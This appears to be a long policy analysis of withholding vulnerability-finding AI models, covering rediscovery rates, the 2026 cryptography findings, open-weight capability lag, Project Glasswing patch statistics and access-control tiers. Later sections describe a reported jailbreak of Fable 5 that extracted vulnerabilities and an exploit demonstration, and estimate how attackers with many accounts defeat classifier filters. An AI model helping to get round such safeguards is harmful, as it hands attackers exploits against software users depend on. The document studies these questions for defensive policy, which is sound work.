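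The lesson for a developer that withholds a model is to count the risk of theft as well as the risk that a rival catches up. Suppose that each month a rival has a 10% chance of matching the model (an invented figure) and a thief has a 3% chance of stealing it. The chance that the developer's lead survives six months is then about 44%, compared with 53% without the risk of theft. A stolen model would also do more lasting damage than a stolen exploit, because no single patch would make it useless.

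### Does AI search make rediscovery more common?

There are good reasons to expect more people to find the same flaws independently now that thousands can use the same few models to search the same code. Ablon and Bogart warned in 2017 that researchers could often find the same flaws, even deeply buried ones, if many of them used the same techniques. Herr and colleagues made a similar point about fuzzers, since anyone can run the same open-source tool and get the same crash.

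More thorough searching also raises the rediscovery rate. If two people each find a random 10% of a program's flaws, each will have found about 10% of the other's. If better tools let each find 60%, the overlap rises to about 60%. In practice the overlap is higher still, because people tend to find the same easy flaws. If AI made rediscovery ten times as fast as in RAND's data, the chance that a given flaw becomes public within six months would rise from 7% to about 52%.

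Evidence from 2026 points in this direction but is not yet enough to calculate a new rate. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's tests, 86% of the confirmed flaws were found by at least two models, though the rate would be lower among people who choose their own targets. Google now pays less for simple Chrome reports, partly because outsiders' finds overlapped with those of its own tools. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI revealed that they had separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

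However, an old model and a new one may find fewer of the same flaws than two copies of the same model would. Mythos Preview found many Firefox flaws after Opus 4.6 had already searched, which suggests this, though a longer search with Opus 4.6 might have found some of them.

How often people rediscover flaws also determines how much good defenders do by fixing the ones they find. Security experts have long disagreed about whether flaws are scarce enough to run out. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) quotes the security writer Dan Geer, who believes flaws are scarce enough for someone to buy them all, but the paper argues that modern software in use always contains more flaws to find. Ablon and Bogart's low collision rate fits either view, because people may seldom find the same flaw when flaws are very numerous or when each one is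 very hard to find.

In a hypothetical case, defenders use a withheld model to find and fix 1,000 flaws during a six-month lead. Attackers would have found 100 of these with older models in that time, and 600 once they had the new model. The early start therefore denies attackers up to 500 flaws that they would have found after the release. But if the software contains so many flaws that attackers with the new model would have found only ten of those 1,000, they will find others instead, and the fixes will have achieved almost nothing.

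Withholding is therefore most useful when others rarely rediscover the flaws during the lead but often do afterwards. Critics who say that older models find the same flaws are arguing that rediscovery is not rare during the lead. If they are right, withholding does less to keep those flaws from attackers, and fixing them becomes more urgent.

### When openness helps defenders

The disclosure debate produced general theories of when secrecy works. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire asked how much a piece of information helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. He argued for publishing information that mainly helps defenders, as open-source programmers do with code, and for keeping information secret if it mainly helps attackers, as an army does with its plans. If information helps both a great deal, he argued for sharing it with selected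 people who can act on it. Project Glasswing takes this last approach.

Swire also explained why secrecy tends to work worse in computing than on a battlefield. A hidden trap is most effective against the first attacker. It becomes less effective when there are many attacks and when attackers learn from each one and share what they learn. An army may walk into a minefield only once, but someone attacking a program can try thousands of times on a private copy and then post the answer online. Openness is also more useful to defenders in computing, because they can change their defences quickly once they know of a weakness.

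Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* whether the same reasoning applies to publishing AI research. They compared how much a publication helps attackers cause harm with how much it helps defenders prevent it. Publication helps attackers less if they would have got the knowledge anyway or can't understand and apply it. How much it helps defenders depends on whether a solution exists, how many people will work on finding it, and how easily it can spread.

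Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, because a vendor can usually write a patch and send it to millions of machines. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that many misuses of AI have no such remedy. If a model writes convincing lies, no patch can make people stop believing them. They conclude that AI researchers should not simply adopt the norms of computer security, but should also learn from other fields.

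Models that find software flaws don't fit this argument neatly. They harm software, where patches work best, so the old norms for handling flaws suit each flaw they find well. But some devices never receive updates, and a model that finds flaws is a different kind of thing from any one of those flaws.

### A model has no patch of its own

A patch removes one flaw. Making a flaw-finding model harmless in the same way would require fixing every flaw it could find in all the software people use now or write later. Defenders can use a head start to fix the most important programs, but they cannot fix everything, so a developer that waits until the model is harmless will never release it.

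Disclosure deadlines do not suit withheld models well either. Project Zero's 90-day deadline puts pressure on vendors because an outsider holds the information and will publish it. A developer that withholds a model judges its own reasons for delay, sets its own deadline, and can extend it whenever it likes. The closest thing to an outside deadline is the arrival of a rival's model, which will come whether or not defenders are ready. Outsiders could add some pressure by demanding a public date for reviewing the decision, but forcing a release on a set date regardless of risk would copy the part of flaw disclosure that suits models least.

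In one respect, withholding a model is easier than withholding a flaw. Once people learn the details of a flaw, they can use them or pass them on, and nobody can take that knowledge back. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a partner's access at any time, but this control lasts only as long as the model's weights stay secure.

The analogy is also less reliable about what defenders gain from disclosure. Publishing a flaw gives them nearly everything they need, since they can patch the program or switch it off, but learning only that a powerful model exists gives them nothing to install. The developer has to find the flaws and report them, or let defenders do so, and these reports then go through coordinated disclosure like any others. A developer can therefore withhold the model and still disclose the flaws it finds. The evidence on deadlines and attacks applies directly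 to disclosing the flaws, but only by analogy to withholding the model.

Fort, who has argued that small models can find many of the same flaws, accepted part of the case for restriction in a comment reported by Slashdot. He thought restriction made "more sense" if developers feared that a model could write new exploits than if they feared that it could find bugs. The history of disclosure partly supports him. Someone else can find a secret flaw and make it public at any time, but people who can't write the exploit still can't use the flaw, even when it is widely known.

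### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In December 2026, developers held back flaws and limited their models at the same time. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, and had reported them to the US government. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer methods, approved by the US standards agency NIST, that are designed to resist attack by quantum computers.

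The companies restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They also added safeguards to keep their commercial and internal models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This goes further than traditional coordinated disclosure because it limits the tool as well as the information.

Patching is also harder here than with ordinary software. If the weakness is in the mathematics, everyone who uses the method has to switch to another one, because a vendor cannot fix it by correcting a few lines of code. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years to switch and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Even after the switch, anyone who had recorded messages encrypted with the old method could still try to read them.

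The attacks also did not seem ready to use. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government of unexpectedly fast progress. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. If so, turning their findings into a working attack would mostly take more search, which anyone who made the same discoveries could also pay for.

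According to a Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), people familiar with the matter said that all three companies had paused such research at the National Security Agency's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. VandeHei was less sure that all three had. The agency was also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work and whether to get a first look at significant findings. Among other things, officials feared that China might steal the research, much as the Shadow Brokers had obtained the agency's own exploits.

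The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts part of this policy in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She supports careful disclosure, especially when people need time to assess a discovery and protect the systems it affects, but she distinguishes this from slowing down discovery itself. Cryptographers trust a method because many capable people have tried and failed to break it, so pausing those attempts reduces the grounds for trust. She adds that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her view of open testing has been standard in her field for decades.

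Goldwasser's example of a discovery that deserved publication was a set of new results about lattices, the mathematical structures on which some post-quantum methods rely. The results were found with AI, and Anthropic had published them a few days earlier, on 30 November. Goldwasser judged that an attack on today's systems would need far more quantum computing resources than were available. Researchers could therefore study the results openly at little risk, while the other findings, which concerned systems already in use, stayed private.

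The two companies' separate discoveries support her claim about containment. If two laboratories found such weaknesses within months, a third could too. The security expert Christopher Soghoian made the same point to Reuters, saying, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The evidence is limited because the companies did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses, and both have far more computing power than most groups.

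Research that a pause prevents can't be stolen, an advantage missing from Goldwasser's argument. But the government was able to warn people on 2 December to change their encryption partly because the companies had looked for weaknesses. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind. The move to post-quantum methods can continue during a pause, but American companies would be slower to learn whether those methods also have weaknesses.

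## How long does the advantage last, and do defenders use it?

The time gained by withholding a model depends on how far behind everyone else is. Most tests of hacking ability suggest a lag of four to seven months, longer than the 90 days that one of Reuters' sources cited. For withholding to reduce harm, defenders have to use those months to find flaws, fix them and get the fixes onto people's machines.

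### Months behind the frontier

The most useful comparison is with open-weight models, because a lead ends when equal capability is available without the same safeguards. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI tested two of the strongest open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. It looked for closed models that had done about as well and counted the months between the closed and open models' releases.

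AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. The easiest suited someone with a technical job but little security knowledge, and the hardest required ten years' experience. AISI also ran the models on The Last Ones, its simulated company network.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
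| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None (worse than Sonnet 4.5) | Over 7 months |

AISI's main estimate of the gap was 4 to 7 months. For open models released between January and September 2025, its internal tests had found a gap of 6 to 10 months, so open models seemed to be catching up. AISI gives less weight to results from its network simulations because it has only a few of them. A model may also stall in these simulations because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task. The testers did not tune the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

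The open models were also much cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus and $1.19 with DeepSeek. An attacker who waits a few months for an open model can therefore also afford far more search, although on that network DeepSeek's model would have gotten stuck in many of the extra runs.

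Later measurements are similar. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that GLM-5.3 scored as well on Epoch AI's index of cyber capability as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Anthropic had introduced Claude Mythos 5 in June. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, so the gap was four months if measured to the launch, or five if measured to the release of the weights.

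The gap in ability can grow even if the gap in months stays the same. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, as of February 2026, the length of hacking task that the best models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months behind can complete tasks a little over half as long as the leader's, and a model seven months behind, about a third as long. If the leaders speed up, the same lag in months leaves the followers further behind in ability. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest network. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models, tested with their safeguards off, got through the hardest network AISI had built in every completed run.

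### How long was Mythos Preview ahead?

Anthropic had a close rival within weeks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which also appeared in April 2026, completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, while a later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be chance. On the six longest of AISI's short tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded every time and GPT-5.5 nearly every time. However, only Mythos Preview completed a second network, which no model had got through before.

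OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 with safeguards, so its release did not end the lead time that matters here. In ExploitGym, the test of exploit writing, those safeguards stopped the model from making any progress. The lead lasts as long as the safeguards do, or until someone publishes a similar model without them.

Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, was the first serious candidate. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. On The Last Ones it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On ExploitBench, the test based on 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, it fully exploited none, while the best closed models averaged 20. Irregular's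 *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly reports that the model was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long attacks but had no verified successes on Irregular's hardest set. Moonshot has since published the weights, as TechInformed reported.

More search would have closed part of this gap. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten, an attacker who ran it 22 times would have a 90% chance of at least one success, but one success in ten attempts is also compatible with a true rate below 1%. The simulated network also has no defenders, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, noted in March that attacks by models of that time were noisy and fairly easy to detect. A similar estimate isn't possible for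 the Chrome flaws because there was no success rate to base it on.

How long the lead lasted therefore depended on the task. Mythos Preview had little lead in finding flaws, because older models could already find many of the same ones. For attacks across a network, the lead lasted about seven months, from 7 April until Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November. That estimate assumes that Mythos 5, the model AISI used for comparison, is at least as capable as Mythos Preview. For exploits against a hardened browser, the lead lasted at least until late July and may continue, since success on simulated networks does not prove that Kimi K3.1 Pro can write such exploits.

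In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic predicted that models at this level would be widely available within 6 to 12 months, or between November 2026 and May 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model, came out at the start of that range, but it is only one model, and in June Anthropic expected "many" companies to have models at this level.

### How a lead shrinks

A developer can do almost nothing about rivals who build an equally good model on their own, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5. If a rival publishes that model's weights, the developer loses its lead permanently. Other ways of losing the lead depend partly on how the developer shares its own model.

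One is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This lets a follower copy abilities without repeating all the research behind them, but it needs a large supply of those answers. The Decoder raised distillation as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's wide gap on exploits. The reasoning would be that if public models refuse to write exploits, and only chosen partners can use the models that do write them, a follower can learn ordinary programming from its rivals' models but not how to write exploits. AISI and CAISI did not test that explanation. If it is right, withholding a model delays access to it and also slows the progress of models that would have been trained on its answers.

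Attackers could also steal access to the model. Someone who stole its weights could run it indefinitely. A partner's login is easier to steal but works only until the developer notices, and each new partner adds more logins. If each partner had a 0.1% chance per month (an invented figure) of letting an intruder use its access, the chance of at least one such breach in six months would be 26% with 50 partners and 70% with 200, roughly the number in Project Glasswing after June. The new partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first, which should reduce the risk from each. Wider access may still be worth the extra risk if the added partners fix enough flaws.

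### From found to fixed

In Project Glasswing, partners searched their own software for flaws, and Anthropic searched open-source projects. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the partners verified at least 129,000 vulnerabilities between April and July. Open-source scanning added 5,500, and more than 33,000 of the combined total were rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic based the partner count on a survey of some of the partners and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

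The announcement does not include how many of the 129,000 the partners fixed. They have good reason to fix flaws in their own products, and there are signs that they did. Anthropic wrote in May that Palo Alto Networks' latest release had over five times as many patches as usual. But without a total that outsiders can check, nobody can say how much the partners used their head start to make their software safer.

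The open-source stream is much easier to follow because Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard with the count at each stage. These are the figures for 2 November, almost seven months after the project began, and they include finds by other Claude models.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Suspected by a model | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
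| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |
| Installed by users | No count |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them, and fewer than 2% of all the possible flaws the models flagged. The second percentage makes patching look worse than it was, because nobody has checked most of those possible flaws and some will be false.

The first delay is human checking. The outside firms reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report, and Anthropic says this step is the bottleneck. Only 1,862 of the reports came through it. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers, often because they had asked for unchecked findings. So as many as 4,100 confirmed flaws had not reached maintainers through the firms, although some of those were already known or needed no report. While a flaw sits in Anthropic's queue, attackers do not learn about it,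 but users are no safer.

The second delay is the time maintainers need to patch flaws. By May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws, and maintainers had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, which is consistent with those numbers only if the average excludes flaws that were still unpatched. In August, TNW (2026) reported that Anthropic was putting $35 million in credits into a fund for open-source security, partly to pay for patching and for tools to automate it, though a person still has to approve every patch.

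Companies patched their own code faster than open-source maintainers did. Anthropic reported that customers of its Claude Security product used Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the product's first three weeks. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. The companies' flaws may have been less serious, and nobody outside had to confirm them. Still, where defenders have little time to fix flaws, they are limited by that shortage rather than by lack of access to the strongest model.

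### A dispute over the numbers

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) puts the results even lower, counting only 217 fixes, 15 of them added since early September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, attributes the difference to two ways of counting. Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings, marks 217 as "fixed", while the dashboard's 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report. The larger number better measures what defenders achieved, though it is still small.

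Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger jumped from 2 in September to 1,670 in November. VulnCheck also cites this rise as a sign that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports wait, but it is weak evidence of that, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of the company's own findings. A flaw that somebody else had already reported may instead be among the 419 withdrawn findings, which also include entries withdrawn for other reasons. The duplicates do show that Anthropic had reported some flaws more than once, which added to the maintainers' work.

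The complaint about quality has better support. Anthropic's 94.2% confirmation rate covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed, about 17% of the total, and includes real flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. Maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. They rated six as low severity and had not yet judged the other nine. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public issues because it receives so many of them.

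Checking flaws carefully before reporting them can help. KIberblick runs a small AI-assisted search and has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, each with a demonstration that maintainers can reproduce. It says maintainers have fixed 80% of them. A search this small proves little about thousands of flaws, and KIberblick has an interest in presenting it well, but the result fits Anthropic's own account of where the bottleneck is. VulnCheck also has an interest, since it sells vulnerability data.

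### Firefox

Firefox shows what defenders can achieve with a lead when one organisation controls the whole process. Mozilla writes most of the browser, employs people to review flaws, and sends updates directly to users. By the April release, Firefox 150, it had fixed the 271 vulnerabilities it found with Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's product page *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, these extra fixes were more than 20 times Mozilla's monthly average.

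So once these flaws were discovered, Mozilla released fixes in about the time Anthropic needed to make its first announcement and enrol its partners. No similar open-weight model existed for months afterwards, and anyone who later used one to search the updated browser would not find those 271 flaws. This is the strongest example of defenders using the lead, although nobody knows how many of the flaws attackers would have found or turned into working exploits.

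A longer search with Opus 4.6 might also have found some of the 271. If it would have found half, the early access was responsible for only the other half, plus any time the newer model saved.

Few open-source projects resemble Mozilla. One volunteer may maintain a small library that companies copy into their products. When the volunteer releases a fix, each company has to add it to its product, test the result and persuade customers to update. Some products, such as routers, may never be updated.

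### The race that begins with a patch

In 2025 the policy researcher Helen Toner called the time between a dangerous AI capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She argued that trying to stop such capabilities from spreading will usually fail, so society should use that time to prepare. AISI similarly calls the gap between closed and open models "preparation time".

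Withholding the stronger model makes patches less useful to attackers while the lead lasts. This partly answers the usual objection that patches show attackers where the flaws were, which leaves people who do not update worse off than before. ExploitBench gives each model the patch as well as the vulnerable program, yet Kimi K3 did not fully exploit any of the flaws. For a target like Chrome, knowing where the flaw was did not make up for a weaker model. The protection is much smaller for software with weaker defences, as Calif's quick exploits for FreeBSD showed.

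Attackers usually exploit flaws faster than organisations install patches. Townsend's report on Rapid7's data for the third quarter of 2026 put the time to exploitation of high-severity flaws at three days. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* estimated that organisations needed about 55 days after a patch appeared to fix half of the critical flaws on the US government's list of exploited flaws. That estimate is older than these models, and some organisations have probably sped up since. At the earlier pace, 96% of the vulnerable systems would remain unpatched after three days.

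It also means that a lead has to last long enough for developers to write a patch and for users to install it. Anthropic normally publishes the details of a flaw about 45 days after a patch becomes available, to give users time to update. At the pace Verizon measured, 57% of systems would still be vulnerable then.

### What is still open when the lead ends?

Suppose vendors fix a share s of the remaining critical flaws each month, and the lead lasts L months. The share still unfixed at the end is

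(1 − s)^L

| Fixed each month | 4-month lead | 7-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 70% | 54% |
| 10% | 66% | 48% | 28% |
| 25% | 32% | 13% | 3% |

If vendors fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month, they will fix 522 of 1,000 critical flaws during a seven-month lead and leave 478. But users will not have installed all of those patches by then, especially the latest ones. If vendors release fixes at the end of each month and half of the still-vulnerable machines update every 55 days, a machine running all the affected software will be exposed to about 665 of the flaws on average when the lead ends. If half updated every week instead, the average would fall to about 535.

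Doubling the rate at which vulnerabilities are fixed would help about as much as doubling the developer's lead. Extending the lead from seven months to 14 would reduce the unfixed share from 48% to 23%. Keeping the lead at seven months but raising the rate of fixing from 10% to 20% a month would reduce it to 21%. A developer has little control over when its rivals catch up, but it can pay people to check reports and write patches.

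The open-source results so far look more like the top row of the table than the bottom one. Maintainers had patched about 12% of reported flaws by November, but many of the reports were recent, so the monthly rate is hard to calculate. Mozilla's results are better than any in the table. The example also treats all flaws as equally useful to attackers, but fixing the 100 that attackers would most likely have used may do more good than fixing 500 chosen at random.

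### Attacks before and after

If withholding a model prevented attacks, attacks should increase once similar models become available without safeguards. There is still little evidence on this, because Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights only in November 2026 and victims often discover an intrusion months after it begins.

Attackers have made little use of the flaws that Anthropic reported. By 9 November, VulnCheck had traced 442 published vulnerabilities to the company or the project and knew of attacks on two of them, or 0.45%. The usual rate is a little over 1%, but two cases are too few to show that the difference is real. The two flaws were in Ghost, a publishing system for websites, and Rejetto HTTP File Server, according to The Hacker News. The Ghost flaw let a visitor read the site's database without logging in. Older models could already exploit many such web flaws, so withholding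 Mythos Preview probably did little to prevent attacks on this one.

VulnCheck takes the low figure as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could equally mean that defenders fixed the dangerous flaws in time, or that attackers had plenty of easier flaws to exploit. The count also leaves out the many flaws that partners fixed quietly in their own products, and those not yet patched.

There were more alarming events in the second half of the year. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a consultancy that works for the US government, mentions reports from mid-August that suspected Chinese state actors had used autonomous AI against several government bodies in an Asian country. In October, a run of critical vulnerabilities in software such as GitLab led some people to speak of "Black October". Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) asks whether the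 dangers of open models, which he had doubted, were beginning to appear. He also mentions suspected thefts of billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but warns that the industry suffered large thefts long before these models existed.

The timing of Black October leaves it unclear whether open models were responsible. It came after Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights but before it published Kimi K3.1 Pro's. It was also mainly a wave of disclosures, which defenders' searches produce too. Lambert's best guess is that the people trying to patch the internet have stepped up their work. He notes that emergency responders were under strain, which a rush to fix flaws may explain.

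Even a clear rise in attacks would be hard to attribute. Attackers rarely reveal which model they used, and harnesses improved in the same months as the models. Closed models also became available, and some users may have got around their safeguards. More flaws became public, which gives attackers more to exploit, whatever tools they use. If defenders look harder for intrusions because they are worried about AI, they will also find more.

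A better test would compare software that Glasswing partners searched early with similar software that nobody searched until later. If the lead helped, attacks on the first group should rise less after November 2026 than attacks on the second. The comparison would be imperfect because Anthropic chose partners whose software matters most, which also makes that software attractive to attackers. Partners would also have to publish what they fixed and when, which most have not done.

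## Is release with safeguards or vetted access a better choice?

Withholding a model keeps it from most defenders as well as from attackers. A developer can make it available to more defenders by letting more people use it while controlling what they do with it. Anthropic tried this with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, but switched the model off for everyone three days later because of a US government order.

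### Four ways to control access

| Choice | Whom it stops | Whom it shuts out | How easily the developer can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside access | All outsiders, unless someone steals the model | All outside defenders | Easily, by admitting users |
| Chosen partners | Anyone who cannot get in through a partner | Most small firms, volunteers and foreign organisations | Easily, partner by partner |
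| Vetted users | Casual misusers, and others who cannot pass as professionals | Defenders who lack credentials or are waiting for approval | Easily, account by account |
| General access with filters and monitoring | People who cannot get past the filters | Defenders whose requests look like attacks | Quickly, but ordinary users lose the model too |

The developer can reverse any of the four choices because the model stays on its servers, but it cannot take back an exploit that someone has already built.

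Filters have trouble with security work because a professional hired to test a company's defences may ask for the same exploit as a criminal. In its account of Fable's safeguards, Anthropic distinguishes the two by who is doing the work and what authorisation they have. Vetting supplies that information, but it takes time and favours people with an employer who can vouch for them.

Vetting also makes filters much more effective, because it makes accounts harder to get. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 1% of an attacker's harmful requests get past a filter. The attacker then has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. If each failure carries a 20% chance that the developer notices and closes the account, the chance of success falls to about 5% per account, but an attacker with 20 accounts is back to 63%. A real attack would usually need many successful requests, not just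 one.

### The schemes in force

Project Glasswing is the main example of partner access. When Anthropic expanded the project in June 2026, the company estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. The project then had about 200 partners, but Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced security tools. Glasswing therefore reached at most about one in a thousand of them.

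Anthropic planned to use its Cyber Verification Program to give more vetted organisations abilities like those of Mythos Preview for specific defensive tasks. By October it was offering three tiers of vetted access. OpenAI's trusted access programme is similar. In May, it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber first to a "vetted" group of defenders, many of whom were already in Glasswing, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

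Fable 5 was Anthropic's attempt at general access. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable's most important safeguard is a set of filters called classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that sort security requests into four categories. Anthropic also trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and it keeps customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse afterwards.

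| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Building exploits, finding flaws that other public models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit these to known users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction to be safe |
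| Benign | Fixing known flaws, debugging, reading logs | Allow |

Blocking requests as a precaution turns away many harmless users because most people who ask about security mean no harm. For example, if one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the classifiers block 99% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones (hypothetical figures), they block about 50 harmless requests for every harmful one.

Since July, Fable has passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8, an older public model. This gives defenders some help without giving attackers anything that wasn't already available. In principle, it withholds only the capability the new model adds, but in practice a classifier has to estimate how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it.

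### The June 2026 directive

Before releasing Fable, Anthropic worked with the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat its safeguards. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic warned at launch that people would probably find narrower ones.

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an exploit, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Gizmodo reported that officials including the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, heard about the research from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and a Glasswing partner.

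On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access to both models for every customer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

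Anthropic replied that evening with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which describes the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It says the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if every company had to recall a model over such a finding, nearly all new releases would stop.

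Anthropic later tested this claim on other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, could produce the same demonstration.

These results are good evidence that the reported outputs gave attackers little they didn't already have, but weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself, because a method demonstrated on easy flaws might also work on hard ones. To find out, testers would need to try it on flaws that the older models cannot find. Anthropic concluded that the method exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models, but it did not publish how many attempts each model needed or what they cost. Riegler and colleagues see the dispute as a failure of measurement, because the two sides had no agreed way to determine how much the jailbreak added to what public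 models could do.

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had switched it off. By then, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong.

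Anthropic also committed to give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide computing power for government research, and help write a voluntary industry standard. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

### The government's reasons

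Just Security noted that the government issued the order without publishing it, explaining it or stating its legal basis. Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on 16 June. It was an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence. The Harvard Law Review pointed out that nobody had settled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's question.

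Officials speaking anonymously gave several reasons for the export controls. One told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration was alarmed by another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos. The administration then asked Anthropic to pause the release but could not persuade it. The official also wanted the model locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. Another official, in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, said the company had been unwilling to address the problem and had lost the administration's trust as a result.

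The government's order seems to have been a response to the jailbreak more than an attempt to gain time for hardening systems. It took Mythos 5 away from partners who were using it to harden software, and the controls ended after Anthropic improved its safeguards. If the aim had been to gain time, it would not matter much that older models could find the flaws in Amazon's report, because the government would have been worried about everything else Fable could do if a better jailbreak appeared.

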